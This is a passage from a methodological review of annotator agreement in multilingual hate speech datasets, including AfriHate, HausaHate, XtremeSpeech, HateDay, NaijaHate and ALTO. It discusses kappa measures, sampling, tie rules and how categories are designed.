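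This is an estimate because it uses the label shares in the gold data, not those of the individual annotators. Majority voting removes dissenting votes, which tends to make a common label look even more common. If individual annotators had chosen "abusive" 81% of the time instead of 84%, kappa would be about 0.48, the same as the Cohen's kappa in the table. Either way, the Twi annotators agreed much less than the published 0.75 suggests. Most of the tweets they labeled were abusive, and it was easy to agree that those were.

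Kinyarwanda hardly changes, because its labels are more evenly spread. Its three annotators agreed well on any of these measures.

For Yorùbá and Tigrinya, the estimate differs greatly from the reported Cohen's kappa. One possible reason is that the two papers used slightly different sets of tweets. *Beyond Majority Voting* had individual labels for 4,178 Yorùbá tweets, about 700 fewer than *AfriHate* contains.

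*AfriHate*'s Amharic annotators reached about 0.6, which rules out the limit of about 0.5 that the two earlier pools of trained native speakers had suggested. The higher figure does not show that these annotators were more careful, because the tweets and annotation tasks differed.

### Agreement on the rare labels

Only 3% of the Yorùbá tweets (150) are hateful, so going from no agreement on them to perfect agreement would raise the free-marginal kappa by less than 0.05. The published kappa of 0.68 mostly measures how well annotators told abusive tweets from neutral ones.

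*AfriHate* gives no agreement figure for the targets. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) notes that datasets in African languages typically report agreement as one overall number, without looking at how it varies during annotation. In its own dataset of 3,565 tweets, which records the time of every annotation, neither annotation speed nor tweet complexity predicted kappa.

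The *AfriHate* researchers did release the individual labels, so anyone can calculate agreement for each label separately.

### Does pre-annotation raise agreement?

The free-marginal kappa averages about 0.73 in the eight languages with a pre-annotation step and 0.58 in the seven without it. A similar gap appears in the fixed-marginal estimates, which average 0.63 and 0.52, and in the reported Cohen's kappas, which average 0.66 and 0.55.

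*AfriHate* attributes the high agreement in Hausa and Zulu to the first pass, and that in Kinyarwanda and Twi to the hand-picked tweets. The simplest explanation is that the selected tweets were easier to label. A person skimming a pool for likely abuse will notice open insults first, and other annotators will recognise those too. If annotators agreed on 95% of clear tweets and 65% of unclear ones, a first pass that raised the share of clear tweets from 24% to 56% would raise kappa from 0.58 to 0.73 without any annotator becoming more consistent.

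The first pass could also lower agreement, because it removes obviously harmless tweets, which are easy to agree on. Which effect is stronger depends on the pool of tweets, and the researchers do not report how much annotators agreed on tweets that had not gone through the first pass.

Another possible cause is that the first judgement influenced the later ones. According to *AfriHate*, each selected tweet has four labels, three from annotators and one from the first pass. If the fourth label repeated one annotator's choice, it would raise a kappa from 0.58 to 0.65, which is about half of the gap.

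The published figures suggest that the researchers left this label out of the calculation. When three annotators choose between three labels and at least two always agree, free-marginal kappa equals the share of tweets on which all three agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports these shares, and for Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Twi, Xhosa and Zulu they are within about one percentage point of *AfriHate*'s kappas. For Twi, all three annotators agree on 75.5% of the tweets and kappa is 0.75. The figures would not match this closely if the calculation had included an extra label that copied an earlier one.

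A weaker influence is still possible. In seven of the eight languages, the pool had three people and every tweet needed three annotators, so the person who selected a tweet as likely abuse must also have labelled it later, unless the researchers left the first readers out of their count. The other two annotators may also have known that someone had selected it. Expecting abuse could raise agreement, but the effect was not overwhelming, since most of the Hausa tweets still ended up neutral.

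The first pass may also have affected the gold labels. If two annotators chose "neutral" and one "abusive", a fourth vote from the first pass could turn a majority into a tie. The first readers only had to say whether a tweet was likely to be hateful or abusive, and *AfriHate* does not explain how that answer counted in a vote among three labels.

The number of annotators could instead explain the difference in agreement. The languages without a first pass had four to eleven annotators, and all but one of the others had three. Three people who all label every tweet have more opportunity to develop shared habits. *Beyond Majority Voting* notes that agreement tends to fall as the number of annotators rises, and gives Somali, Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic as examples. Among these four, however, kappa rises with the number of annotators, from 0.36 with seven to 0.60 with eleven. Igbo had six annotators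 and one of the highest kappas.

The subject matter also differs. In Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, which had no first pass, most of the recorded hate is political, and annotators may find it hard to separate hatred of a party's supporters from harsh criticism. But Kinyarwanda, whose recorded hate is also mostly political, had the highest agreement among annotators.

The 15 languages differ in so many ways that their averages cannot isolate the effect of the first pass, but a small experiment could. In one of the eight languages, the same annotators could label a mix of 500 tweets from the original pool and 500 that the first reader had selected, without knowing which were which. The difference in kappa between the two sets would show how much the selection affects agreement.

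### Ties

*AfriHate* describes the gold label as the one chosen by two out of three annotators or three out of four, which doesn't cover a two-two split among four annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting*, which shares some researchers with *AfriHate*, reports that such ties were labelled "hate" in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá, the languages with four annotators per tweet.

The threshold for hate is therefore lower in these five languages. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of calling a doubtful tweet hateful and a 70% chance of choosing one particular other label. The tweet ends up as "hate" 22% of the time with three annotators and 35% of the time with four annotators and the tie rule, even though each annotator is just as likely to call it hateful.

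The tie rule may be sensible for a dataset meant to find hate, since it keeps cases that half of the annotators thought serious, but it makes the languages harder to compare. Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic have the highest shares of hate in the collection, and the rule must account for some of that. It is probably not the main cause, because the same rule was applied to Yorùbá, where only 3% of tweets are hateful. Neither paper reports the number of ties.

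The rule does not cover a tie between "abusive" and "neutral", or three annotators who choose three different labels. *AfriHate* does not explain how these cases were handled, but kappa and unanimity match closely in six languages, which suggests that three-way splits were rare there.

### Many languages, few people

*AfriHate* covers far more languages than any other dataset discussed so far, but few viewpoints within each. In seven languages, the same three people annotated all the tweets, so any two of them can decide every label. In Nigerian Pidgin, two people who share an opinion could decide more than 10,000 labels.

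Several of the languages are also spoken in more than one country. Swahili has speakers in at least seven, from Kenya to Mozambique, and five annotators cannot include one from each. The researchers say they recruited people from different social and cultural backgrounds, but they give no breakdown by region, age, gender or politics. Readers cannot check, for example, whether any Tigrinya annotator supported the parties that the tweets attack.

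High agreement in a pool of three is therefore ambiguous. The Zulu annotators' 0.81 could mean that most Zulu speakers would give the same labels, or that three people with similar backgrounds understood one another well. The language lead may also have raised the agreement, because one person who corrects the others' work tends to bring their labels closer to his or her own view. A second Zulu pool, recruited separately and given the same guidelines, would help decide between these explanations.

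AfriHate acknowledges that its annotators cannot represent every view of what counts as hate. It asks developers not to use models trained on its data to remove posts automatically, and to keep native or near-native speakers involved in decisions.

### Grouping annotators by agreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* tries to use the annotators' disagreements instead of discarding them. It calculates Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators on the tweets both labelled. A standard clustering algorithm then puts annotators who often agree into the same group, usually forming three groups. The majority within each group decides that group's label for a tweet, and a further annotator breaks ties.

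A classifier then learns to predict each group's label, and the majority of its predictions is the final answer. The method needs no information about the annotators beyond an anonymous number, so it suits a dataset that does not publish their backgrounds.

Clustering annotators is of limited use when the pool is small. Where the same three people label every tweet, each is already a separate group, so clustering changes nothing. It changed the grouping in only five of the 12 *AfriHate* languages in the study: Amharic, Igbo, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Their pools have six to eleven people, so three groups average two to four members each.

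Agreement alone also cannot show why annotators belong in the same group. Two annotators may share a political outlook or a misunderstanding of the guidelines. A careless annotator will agree with nobody and could be counted as a separate "perspective".

The reported gains look large but are measured against a weak baseline. Averaged over the five languages, the macro F1 was 0.68 for a classifier trained on majority labels and 0.75 for the best version of the clustering method. In Zulu the majority-label classifier scored 0.21, about what a program would get by giving every tweet the same label, while *AfriHate* reports 0.81 for the same language model trained on majority labels. *AfriHate* trained its classifiers for 20 passes through the data, and *Beyond Majority Voting* trained its classifiers for three.

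Most of the gain disappears when the baseline is *AfriHate*'s own scores, which average 0.73 across the five languages. The two papers split the data differently, so this comparison is rough. Clustering also had no consistent advantage over modelling each annotator separately. One of the three ways of combining predictions gives each annotator or group its own output layer, and it averaged 0.72 for groups and 0.71 for individuals.

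The study scored every prediction against the majority's gold label, so a method that perfectly preserved a minority's view would lose points whenever that view differed from the majority's. To find out whether the groups represent real differences of opinion, the researchers could instead test each group's predictions on new tweets labelled by its own members.

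## Native speakers who are also experts: HausaHate and XtremeSpeech

*AfriHate* trained the native speakers it recruited, but some native speakers are already experts. In *Large language models identify immigration attitudes in online discourse regardless of language*, two annotators per language labelled tweets by their attitude to immigration. For most languages, both were native speakers, but for Indonesian, Hungarian, Korean and Arabic, one of the two worked from Google's machine translations. Some annotators were also experts on immigration.

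*Hate speech detection with ADHAR* used three annotators for its Arabic dataset, all of them native speakers and experts in several Arabic dialects. HausaHate used native speakers who work in language technology, and XtremeSpeech used local fact-checkers.

### Three Hausa-speaking researchers

Vargas, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) collected 2,000 Hausa comments posted on Facebook in 2021 and 2022 for *HausaHate*. They asked native speakers for search terms and focused on terrorism and on the Fulani, an ethnic group of mostly Muslim herders, many of whom speak Hausa as their first language. When Facebook restricted automatic collection after 1,364 comments, they copied the other 636 by hand.

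HausaHate's annotators were three native speakers from Nigeria, all with doctorates and experience in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Vargas and colleagues argue that only experts should label hate speech. But these annotators were experts in language processing, whereas the activists in Waseem's experiment knew the abuse itself. HausaHate also had no other group of annotators for comparison, so it provides no evidence that their expertise helped.

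Annotators first decided whether a comment was offensive, meaning that it used a term pejoratively. They then labelled the target of each offensive comment as race (which included ethnicity, religion and colour), gender (hostility to women) or none. They could open the original post and read the neighbouring comments. The majority label became the gold label.

Cohen's kappa for offensiveness was between 0.75 and 0.82 for the three pairs of annotators, with an average of 0.79. Vargas and colleagues call this "79%" agreement, but with about a third of the comments offensive, a kappa of 0.79 means that two annotators agreed on about 91% of comments. The average kappa for targets was 0.60.

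The target question also asked annotators to separate hate speech from ordinary insults, since an offensive comment counts as hate speech only if it has a target. The lower kappa for targets could therefore come from disagreement over that distinction rather than from confusing race with gender. Vargas and colleagues do not say which comments they included in this kappa. If they used only the 678 offensive ones, annotators agreed on about 78% of them.

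### Two Hausa datasets compared

HausaHate's labels correspond roughly to AfriHate's if an offensive comment with a target counts as hate and one without a target as abuse.

| | HausaHate | *AfriHate*, Hausa only |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,000 comments | 6,644 tweets |
| Annotators | 3 | 3 |
| Hate | 456 (23%) | 343 (5%) |
| Other abuse | 222 (11%) | 2,336 (35%) |
| Neither | 1,322 (66%) | 3,965 (60%) |
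| Types of target offered | 2 | 6 |
| Targets recorded | 456 | 72 |
| Published kappa | 0.79 (Cohen's, offensive or not) | 0.75 (free-marginal, three labels) |

*AfriHate* lists more types of target than HausaHate, but its Hausa data contain no attacks on disability or political affiliation and only two on gender. HausaHate has 65 comments attacking women and provides more examples for training a classifier on Hausa targets.

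HausaHate's "race" label combines ethnic and religious targets, whereas *AfriHate* records 32 ethnic and 38 religious targets separately. Combining them spares annotators a difficult choice when a comment attacks the Fulani as both an ethnic group and Muslims. Given the search terms, many of the 391 "race" comments probably concern the Fulani, so a classifier trained on them might not recognise hatred of other groups.

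The two kappas cannot be compared directly. If AfriHate's "hateful" and "abusive" labels were merged, a kappa that accounts for label frequencies would be at least 0.65. It would reach HausaHate's 0.79 if about two fifths of the annotators' disagreements were between these two labels, because merging removes those disagreements. The published figures therefore do not show which dataset's three annotators agreed more, but the individual annotators' labels in AfriHate could.

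### Fact-checkers who chose the passages

In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022), Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues wanted local communities, rather than companies or governments, to define harmful speech. Their dataset, XtremeSpeech, contains 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. "Extreme speech" is a term from anthropology for speech that pushes the boundaries of civil language.

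The anthropologists on the team looked for fact-checking companies and interviewed individual fact-checkers about their familiarity with extreme speech and their knowledge of local communities. They recruited 13 people, all native speakers and none employed by a social media company or a large media corporation. Fact-checkers regularly encounter extreme speech, the people who spread it and the people it targets. Their work makes them experts, but they don't necessarily belong to the groups under attack; a German fact-checker, for example, may know a lot about abuse of immigrants without having received any.

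The fact-checkers helped to design the labels and chose the passages themselves, from sources such as WhatsApp groups in Brazil and Facebook in India. They entered each passage in an online form, labelled it and received €1.50. They collected no neutral passages, so every passage has one of three labels:

- Derogatory speech is uncivil speech about a group, an individual or an institution of power, such as the government. It calls for moderation but not usually removal.
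- Exclusionary speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group.
- Dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. It must call for harm, come from an influential speaker, reach an audience with grievances, target a historically disadvantaged group and have an influential means of spreading.

Platforms should usually remove exclusionary and dangerous speech. Attacks on institutions of power count as derogatory, however harsh they are, to protect political debate.

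To measure agreement, the researchers divided each country's fact-checkers into two groups, which labelled samples of each other's passages. The groups checked 2,500 passages per country. The person checking a passage saw only its text, not the label given by the person who had found it.

| Country | People | Derogatory / exclusionary / dangerous | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa | Kappa for targets |
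|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3 | 93 / 2 / 4% | 86% | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 4 | 53 / 47 / 0.3% | 68% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| India | 4 | 44 / 28 / 27% | 40% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Kenya | 2 | 65 / 20 / 15% | 58% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The free-marginal figures are calculated from the observed agreement. For all four countries together, Cohen's kappa was 0.23 for the three labels and 0.69 for targets.

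### Are the categories to blame?

In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru published *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an audit of 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. The lowest agreement they found was Kenya's 0.13. They interpret such figures as "evidence about taxonomies, not about annotators". The Kenyan annotators were trained and local, so if they could not agree whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, the simplest explanation is that the categories do not match distinctions people in Kenya share. In support, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru point out that agreement is highest where a language community designed its own labels, and lowest where a severity scale meant for comparing countries is applied to one country.

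This supporting comparison is weak. The fact-checkers helped design XtremeSpeech's labels, so outsiders did not simply impose them. *AfriHate* used the same three labels for Hausa and Swahili, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.55, so the labels alone cannot explain that difference. The audit also compares AfriHate's free-marginal kappas with XtremeSpeech's Cohen's kappa. When both are measured the same way, the gap between AfriHate's Swahili data and the Kenyan passages shrinks from 0.42 to 0.18. The audit also treats the Kenyan figure as a Swahili one, but only 8% of the passages are entirely in Swahili, while 52% are entirely in English and the rest mix the two.

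The agreement on targets is better evidence for the audit's conclusion. In India, the same annotators reading the same passages had a kappa of 0.81 for the target and 0.11 for the severity. Annotators who could not read the passages or clicked at random would not agree so well on whom the passages attacked. Naming the target is easier, since many passages mention the group, but the high agreement on targets makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the low agreement on severity.

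A multilingual model trained on the Indian labels found 81% of the passages labelled "dangerous" in one held-out sample and 74% in another, while the human checkers confirmed only about 5%. This also suggests that the people who found the passages applied the label consistently enough for a model to learn it, even though their colleagues disagreed. But the model may have learned only which topics each person collected.

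None of this shows that the categories are at fault, because competent people can also disagree for other reasons.

### Skewed labels and missing context

Skewed labels could partly explain the low kappas. *Analyzing hate speech dynamics on Twitter/X* suggests the same explanation for low agreement among a team of linguists and psychologists, who were labelling features that rarely occurred. Skew clearly affects the Brazilian figure, where kappa is 0.08 despite 86% agreement. But it cannot explain the result for India, where the labels are the most evenly distributed and both measures show almost no agreement beyond chance.

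Even in Brazil, the low kappa reflects a real problem. The next table shows how often the checker confirmed the label given by the person who found the passage. The last column combines "exclusionary" and "dangerous" into one label for speech that platforms should remove.

| Country | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous | Should be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 91% | 13% | 6% | 7% |
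| Germany | 73% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| India | 72% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Kenya | 69% | 12% | 57% | 43% |

When a Brazilian fact-checker had marked a passage for removal, a colleague agreed 7% of the time. When the first fact-checker had labelled it "derogatory", the colleague wanted it removed 9% of the time. The original label therefore did not help predict whether a colleague would want the passage removed. In Germany it did, with corresponding figures of 62% and 27%.

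Merging exclusionary and dangerous speech into one label would leave kappa roughly unchanged, at about 0.35 in Germany, 0.11 in India and 0.12 in Kenya, as estimated from the table's percentages and the label shares. Kappa should rise if annotators mainly confused those two labels, so their main disagreement is over what platforms should remove, which is the decision the labels were meant to support.

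Letting the annotators choose the passages affected agreement partly by leaving out neutral passages, which are the easiest cases. Suppose the Kenyan annotators had also labelled an equal number of harmless posts and agreed on all of them. Their observed agreement would rise from 58% to 79% and their kappa from 0.13 to about 0.66, without any change in how they judged extreme speech. Perfect agreement on harmless posts is a generous assumption, but the example shows why XtremeSpeech cannot fairly be compared with datasets that are half neutral.

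The checker also had only the text, whereas whoever found the passage had probably seen who wrote it and where it was spreading. This matters because most of the criteria for dangerous speech concern the speaker, the audience or the means of spreading it. HausaHate's annotators, by contrast, could all look up the original post. Missing context would explain why checkers in Brazil, Germany and India rejected almost every "dangerous" label, although Germany had only 16 such passages. It does not explain why checkers confirmed 57% of these labels in Kenya.

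### The Kikuyu and the Kalenjin

The Kenyan annotators disagreed mainly about exclusionary speech. They confirmed that label for only 12% of passages, and the percentages imply that they called at least two thirds of the exclusionary passages merely derogatory.

One possible reason is a disagreement that Maronikolakis and colleagues found when they discussed the inconsistent labels with the annotators. The Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, who make up about 17% and 13% of Kenya's population, were the ethnic groups in power. One annotator considered them ethnic minorities because political conflicts often set them against everyone else. The other had labelled them "indigenous groups", and did not consider them minorities because they are large and strongly represented in government.

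The disagreement was about the target, but it could easily have affected the severity label too, because speech counts as exclusionary only if it attacks a vulnerable group. An annotator who sees the Kikuyu as an embattled minority could call an attack on them exclusionary, while one who sees them as holding power could call the same words derogatory. Both would be applying the definition correctly, and their labels would differ because they disagree about politics.

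Maronikolakis and colleagues added a new target, "large ethnic groups", and had the annotators relabel all the passages that the change might affect. The new target applies to 2,273 passages, about 45% of the Kenyan passages that attack a group, so the dispute concerned many passages. They do not say whether the kappa of 0.13 dates from before or after the relabelling. A separate agreement figure for these passages would show how much of the low agreement the dispute caused.

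The small pool makes the result harder to interpret. Kenya had only two annotators, both men, so a personal difference between them would look the same in its kappa as a division in Kenyan society. With more annotators, the researchers could have checked whether opinions followed political or ethnic lines. A small pool does not in itself lower agreement, as HausaHate's three annotators show.

### What training can repair

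The audit's Swahili example suggests that some disagreement can be reduced by training annotators to use the same categories. Such training would be unlikely to help much if the categories were the only problem. In Onyango, Obuhuma and Wanzare's (2024) dataset of political tweets, kappa rose from 0.435 to 0.552 over successive rounds of annotation, closing about a fifth of the gap to perfect agreement.

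Onuoha and colleagues do not report what changed between the rounds. More training may have helped, but clearer guidelines, different annotators or easier tweets could have had the same effect. If annotators relabelled tweets they had already discussed, the rise could be partly due to them remembering the agreed answers. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need new tweets of similar difficulty, labelled independently before and after it.

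Training can correct a misunderstanding of the rules, such as the belief that any insult to a politician is exclusionary. But a checker who sees only the text still cannot know how influential the speaker is. A rule stating whether the Kikuyu count as vulnerable would probably also raise agreement, as the detailed guidelines did for Röttger and colleagues' crowd workers, but the annotators could still disagree about Kenyan politics.

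Swahili tweets that appear in both *AfriHate* and the political dataset could help test the audit's argument. The two datasets draw on the same three older collections but use different labels. Onuoha and colleagues suggest comparing the labels on these shared tweets to see how much a judgement depends on the categories. The comparison would be more informative if the same people applied both sets of labels, because otherwise a difference could come from the annotators instead of the categories.

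## How agreement changes with the type of label: two multilingual studies from 2026

Asking the same people several questions about the same posts is one way to find out whether low agreement comes from the categories or the annotators. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. To measure how much hate speech Twitter removed, they needed labels for 540,000 tweets. They found that about 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after posting.

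### Eight languages and four countries

All the tweets come from the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022. The researchers drew samples in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and from four countries where Twitter users mostly wrote in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Each of the 12 samples contains 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. Unlike *AfriHate*, the study used no keyword search or pre-annotation.

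The 36 annotators, three per sample, had annotation experience and knew the local setting. The researchers call them native speakers but also accepted people with near-native proficiency. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier release from the same project, lists a German citizen among the English annotators and a Mexican citizen among the Portuguese.

Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The definition of hate followed Twitter's policy, which covered attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion, gender and sexual orientation. HateDay had also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and put the hateful share of German tweets at 1.0%, compared with 0.25% under Twitter's policy.

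The lead author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labeled hateful, and corrected labels that did not fit the policy. The researchers do not explain how one person checked tweets in eight languages. The review did not include hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

### Agreement by label

The next table gives the kappas for four labels. Those for violent hate are Cohen's and the others are Fleiss'.

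| Sample | Hateful, offensive or neutral | Violent or non-violent hate | Scam | Adult content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
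| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| India | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Kenya | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Nigeria | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| United States | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

For the three-way label, kappa was 0.50 overall, averaging 0.47 across the languages and 0.57 across the countries. These values are moderate, but annotators rarely disagreed. In HateDay, all three annotators chose the same label for 93.4% of tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%, so about 95.5% of label pairs matched, which gives a free-marginal kappa of 0.93.

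The two kappas differ so much because nearly all the tweets are neutral. High agreement therefore could not show that annotators were paying attention, so the researchers hid four clear cases of hate, scams or adult content in every batch of 2,500 tweets. If an annotator missed any of them, the researchers returned the whole batch.

The annotators' origins may explain some of the differences in agreement between samples. HateDay's English annotators came from the United States, Nigeria and Germany, and its Arabic annotators from Egypt, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. Both groups had kappas just above 0.4, whereas three annotators from Germany reached 0.62 on German tweets. This would fit a trade-off between varied viewpoints and reliability. But the three annotators of Spanish tweets all came from Mexico and had the lowest kappa, 0.36, perhaps because they found tweets from other Spanish-speaking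 countries hard to judge. The samples also contain different amounts of hateful and offensive language, which affects kappa whoever the annotators are.

### Why a finer label can be more reliable

Two annotators answered the question about violence, and only for tweets that already had a majority label of "hate". Kappa averaged 0.67 across the languages, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79. It was higher than for the three-way label in seven of the eight languages and the same in German.

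The second question was easier partly because the first had removed many of the doubtful cases. Once annotators had decided whether an insult attacked a protected group, they only had to look for a direct threat or a call for physical harm or extermination, which is often clear from the words. In HatEval, by contrast, the crowd's confidence was lower for the finer labels, possibly because the platform counted blank answers from workers who saw no hate.

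Like the tweets that *AfriHate*'s first readers overlooked, violent tweets that the majority did not recognise as hate are missing from the kappa of 0.67. The kappa therefore does not mean that annotators could reliably find violent hate among ordinary tweets.

The pattern also did not hold in the four country samples, where the kappa for violence averaged 0.49 and was lower than the kappa for the three-way label in all four. These figures are less certain because violent hate was rare. Only two of the 52 hateful tweets in the random sample from the United States were violent. The American kappa of 0.39 covers 137 hateful tweets, even with the tweets chosen for engagement included, and a few disagreements could have changed it considerably.

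Scams and adult content show how much a label's rarity can affect kappa. The researchers asked about both on the same 300,000 tweets. Raw agreement was above 97% for each, but kappa averaged 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content across the languages. In the random tweets labelled for both, about 0.18% were scams and 1.6% were adult content. Two annotators who each recognised 80% of the cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other tweets would have a kappa of about 0.47 at the rate for scams and 0.74 at the rate for adult content.

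Rarity alone would explain about half of the gap. The rest probably arises because scams are hard to recognise. Whether an offer is a scam depends on what its author intends, but the annotators saw only the text, and a fraudulent offer can read like an ordinary advertisement. India had the most scams in its random sample, 66, and a kappa of 0.62. Kenya had almost as many, 63, but a kappa of only 0.30, so agreement does not depend only on the number of cases.

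### What random sampling does to the figures

Researchers building hate speech datasets usually avoid such rare labels by searching for posts that are likely to be hateful. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) did this for the Nigerian tweets in *NaijaHate* but also labelled a large random sample. The same four annotators worked on all the data, with three labelling each tweet. The four were a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yoruba woman.

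The researchers selected tweets in four ways. They searched for insults and the names of groups that are often attacked. They then trained a classifier on the results, used it to find more tweets, and retrained it 25 times. For testing, they collected the tweets that ten classifiers scored as most hateful, and drew 30,000 tweets at random.

The next table shows how the share of hateful tweets would affect agreement if the annotators' accuracy stayed the same. It uses the two annotators from the scam example, who each recognise 80% of the hateful tweets, wrongly call 0.1% of the others hateful, and make their errors independently.

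| NaijaHate sample | Tweets | Hateful | Agreement in the example | Kappa in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 1,607 | 33% | 89% | 0.73 |
| Suggested by a classifier | 2,405 | 25–31% | 90–92% | 0.73–0.75 |
| Highest-scored tweets | 1,965 | 50% | 84% | 0.66 |
| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | 99.7% | 0.45 |
| All four together | 35,976 | about 6% | 98% | 0.77 |

The two annotators almost always agree on the random sample, but their kappa is lowest there. With so few hateful tweets, even an error rate of 0.1% produces almost as many tweets wrongly labelled hateful as correctly labelled hateful. Pooling the samples gives a higher kappa than any single sample because it combines many easy neutral tweets with the hateful ones that the searches found.

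Tonneau and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 for the combined NaijaHate data. Only 49 of its roughly 2,200 hateful tweets come from the random sample, so we can infer almost nothing from this figure about how well annotators agree on hate as it normally occurs.

A similar change may have affected the HateDay annotators. During training, they labelled sets of 100 posts from older hate speech datasets until alpha reached 0.7. In the later study, which used mostly random tweets, kappa was 0.50. The lower share of hate could explain the drop even if the annotators were just as careful. Stopping at the first set that reached 0.7 would also have inflated the training figure, since a group can reach that level on one set by chance.

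Random sampling also finds a different kind of hate. About 94% of the hateful tweets in NaijaHate's random sample contained none of the search terms, compared with 7.5% of those in the keyword sample. A kappa from a keyword sample therefore measures agreement on a kind of hate that seems to be uncommon on Nigerian Twitter.

Classifiers' measured performance falls even more than kappa. Tonneau and colleagues used average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks hateful posts above others. Their classifiers averaged 74% on held-out tweets from the first two samples, 82% on the highest-scored tweets and 21% on the random ones. In HateDay, the corresponding figures were 40% on older academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets.

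Much of this follows from the share of posts that are hateful. A classifier might find 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. About 98% of the posts it flags would be hateful if a third of all posts were, but only about 11% would be if 0.16% of all posts were. The models in both studies predate current ones, but a newer model would face the same problem unless it wrongly flagged far fewer posts.

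Annotator disagreement may also lower the scores. The hateful tweets that HateDay's best classifiers missed were more likely to have been called hateful by only two of the three annotators, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be tweets that people disagree on too.

### Three questions about gender-based violence

Random sampling gives a realistic share of hate but too few examples for detailed labels. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, found only 17 cases of gender-based violence in HateDay's 45,000 Kenyan tweets. They sought out such content for their own dataset of 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Community members sent in posts through messaging apps, and the researchers searched X for keywords chosen by local civil society organisations. They then used classifiers to pick varied and uncertain cases for annotation.

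The annotators were women from the regions studied, all native speakers who were members of the partner organisations or consultants for them. Each language was meant to have two annotators and an expert in gendered disinformation who settled their disagreements. The published list has three women from Jordan and Lebanon for Arabic, four from Kenya for Swahili (one of them a replacement), and only two, from Benin and Nigeria, for French.

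Annotators first marked whether a post was about women, girls or sexual and gender minorities, whether or not it was harmful. Two tiers of labels then described the harm:

- Tier 1 separates harassment and hate speech, threats and incitement, doxxing (publishing someone's private information or threatening to) and posts without gender-based violence.
- Tier 2 divides these further. Harassment, for example, can be derogation (open abuse), animosity (hidden or indirect hostility), objectification or sexual harassment.

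| Krippendorff's alpha | Arabic | French | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered or not | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Tier 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Tier 2 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

In Arabic, agreement was lowest on the question that looks simplest. One difficulty was how to label posts that insult a man with a slur for women. After discussing them, the annotators decided that such posts were gendered but usually not gender-based violence, and relabelled the earlier posts. If the alphas include the new labels, some of the agreement comes from discussion rather than independent judgement.

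In Arabic and Swahili, alpha was higher for Tier 2 than for Tier 1. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that annotators found the detailed label easier once they had agreed on the broad one, as with violent hate on Twitter. But they do not state which posts each alpha covers.

French showed the opposite pattern. Of 382 French posts with a settled label of harassment, at most 136 (36%) also have a settled Tier 2 label for the kind of harassment. The figure is 72% for Arabic and 69% for Swahili. Most of the settled French Tier 2 labels are "animosity", whereas "derogation" is the most common in the other two languages. Animosity is hidden hostility, which depends more on interpretation than open abuse does, so French annotators may have agreed less because their posts were harder to label, not because they were less careful.

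Zhang and colleagues describe their alphas as broadly consistent with AfriHate's kappas of 0.46 to 0.81. AfriHate's kappas are free-marginal, so the comparison makes ALTO's agreement look worse than it is.

### "Damning"

One Tier 2 label, "damning", is for posts that ask God or another spiritual power to harm someone. In ALTO's example, the poster wishes for God to give a woman brain cancer. The label comes from an earlier dataset of misogyny in Levantine Arabic. Zhang and colleagues report 22 cases in Arabic, but their table of settled labels lists 20 in Arabic, one in French and none in Swahili.

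This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 20 posts are about 7% of the Arabic posts with a settled label of gender-based violence. At the same rate, French would have about 29 such posts and Swahili about 26.

People may also curse this way in French and Swahili, even though the label appears only in the Arabic data. Similarly, doxxing has 87 cases in Swahili and none in Arabic or French, yet private information can be published in any language. The keywords and the submitted posts differed between languages, and either difference could have produced the zeros. French and Swahili annotators may also have labelled curses as derogation or threats. Giving all three teams translations of the same 50 curses would test this explanation.

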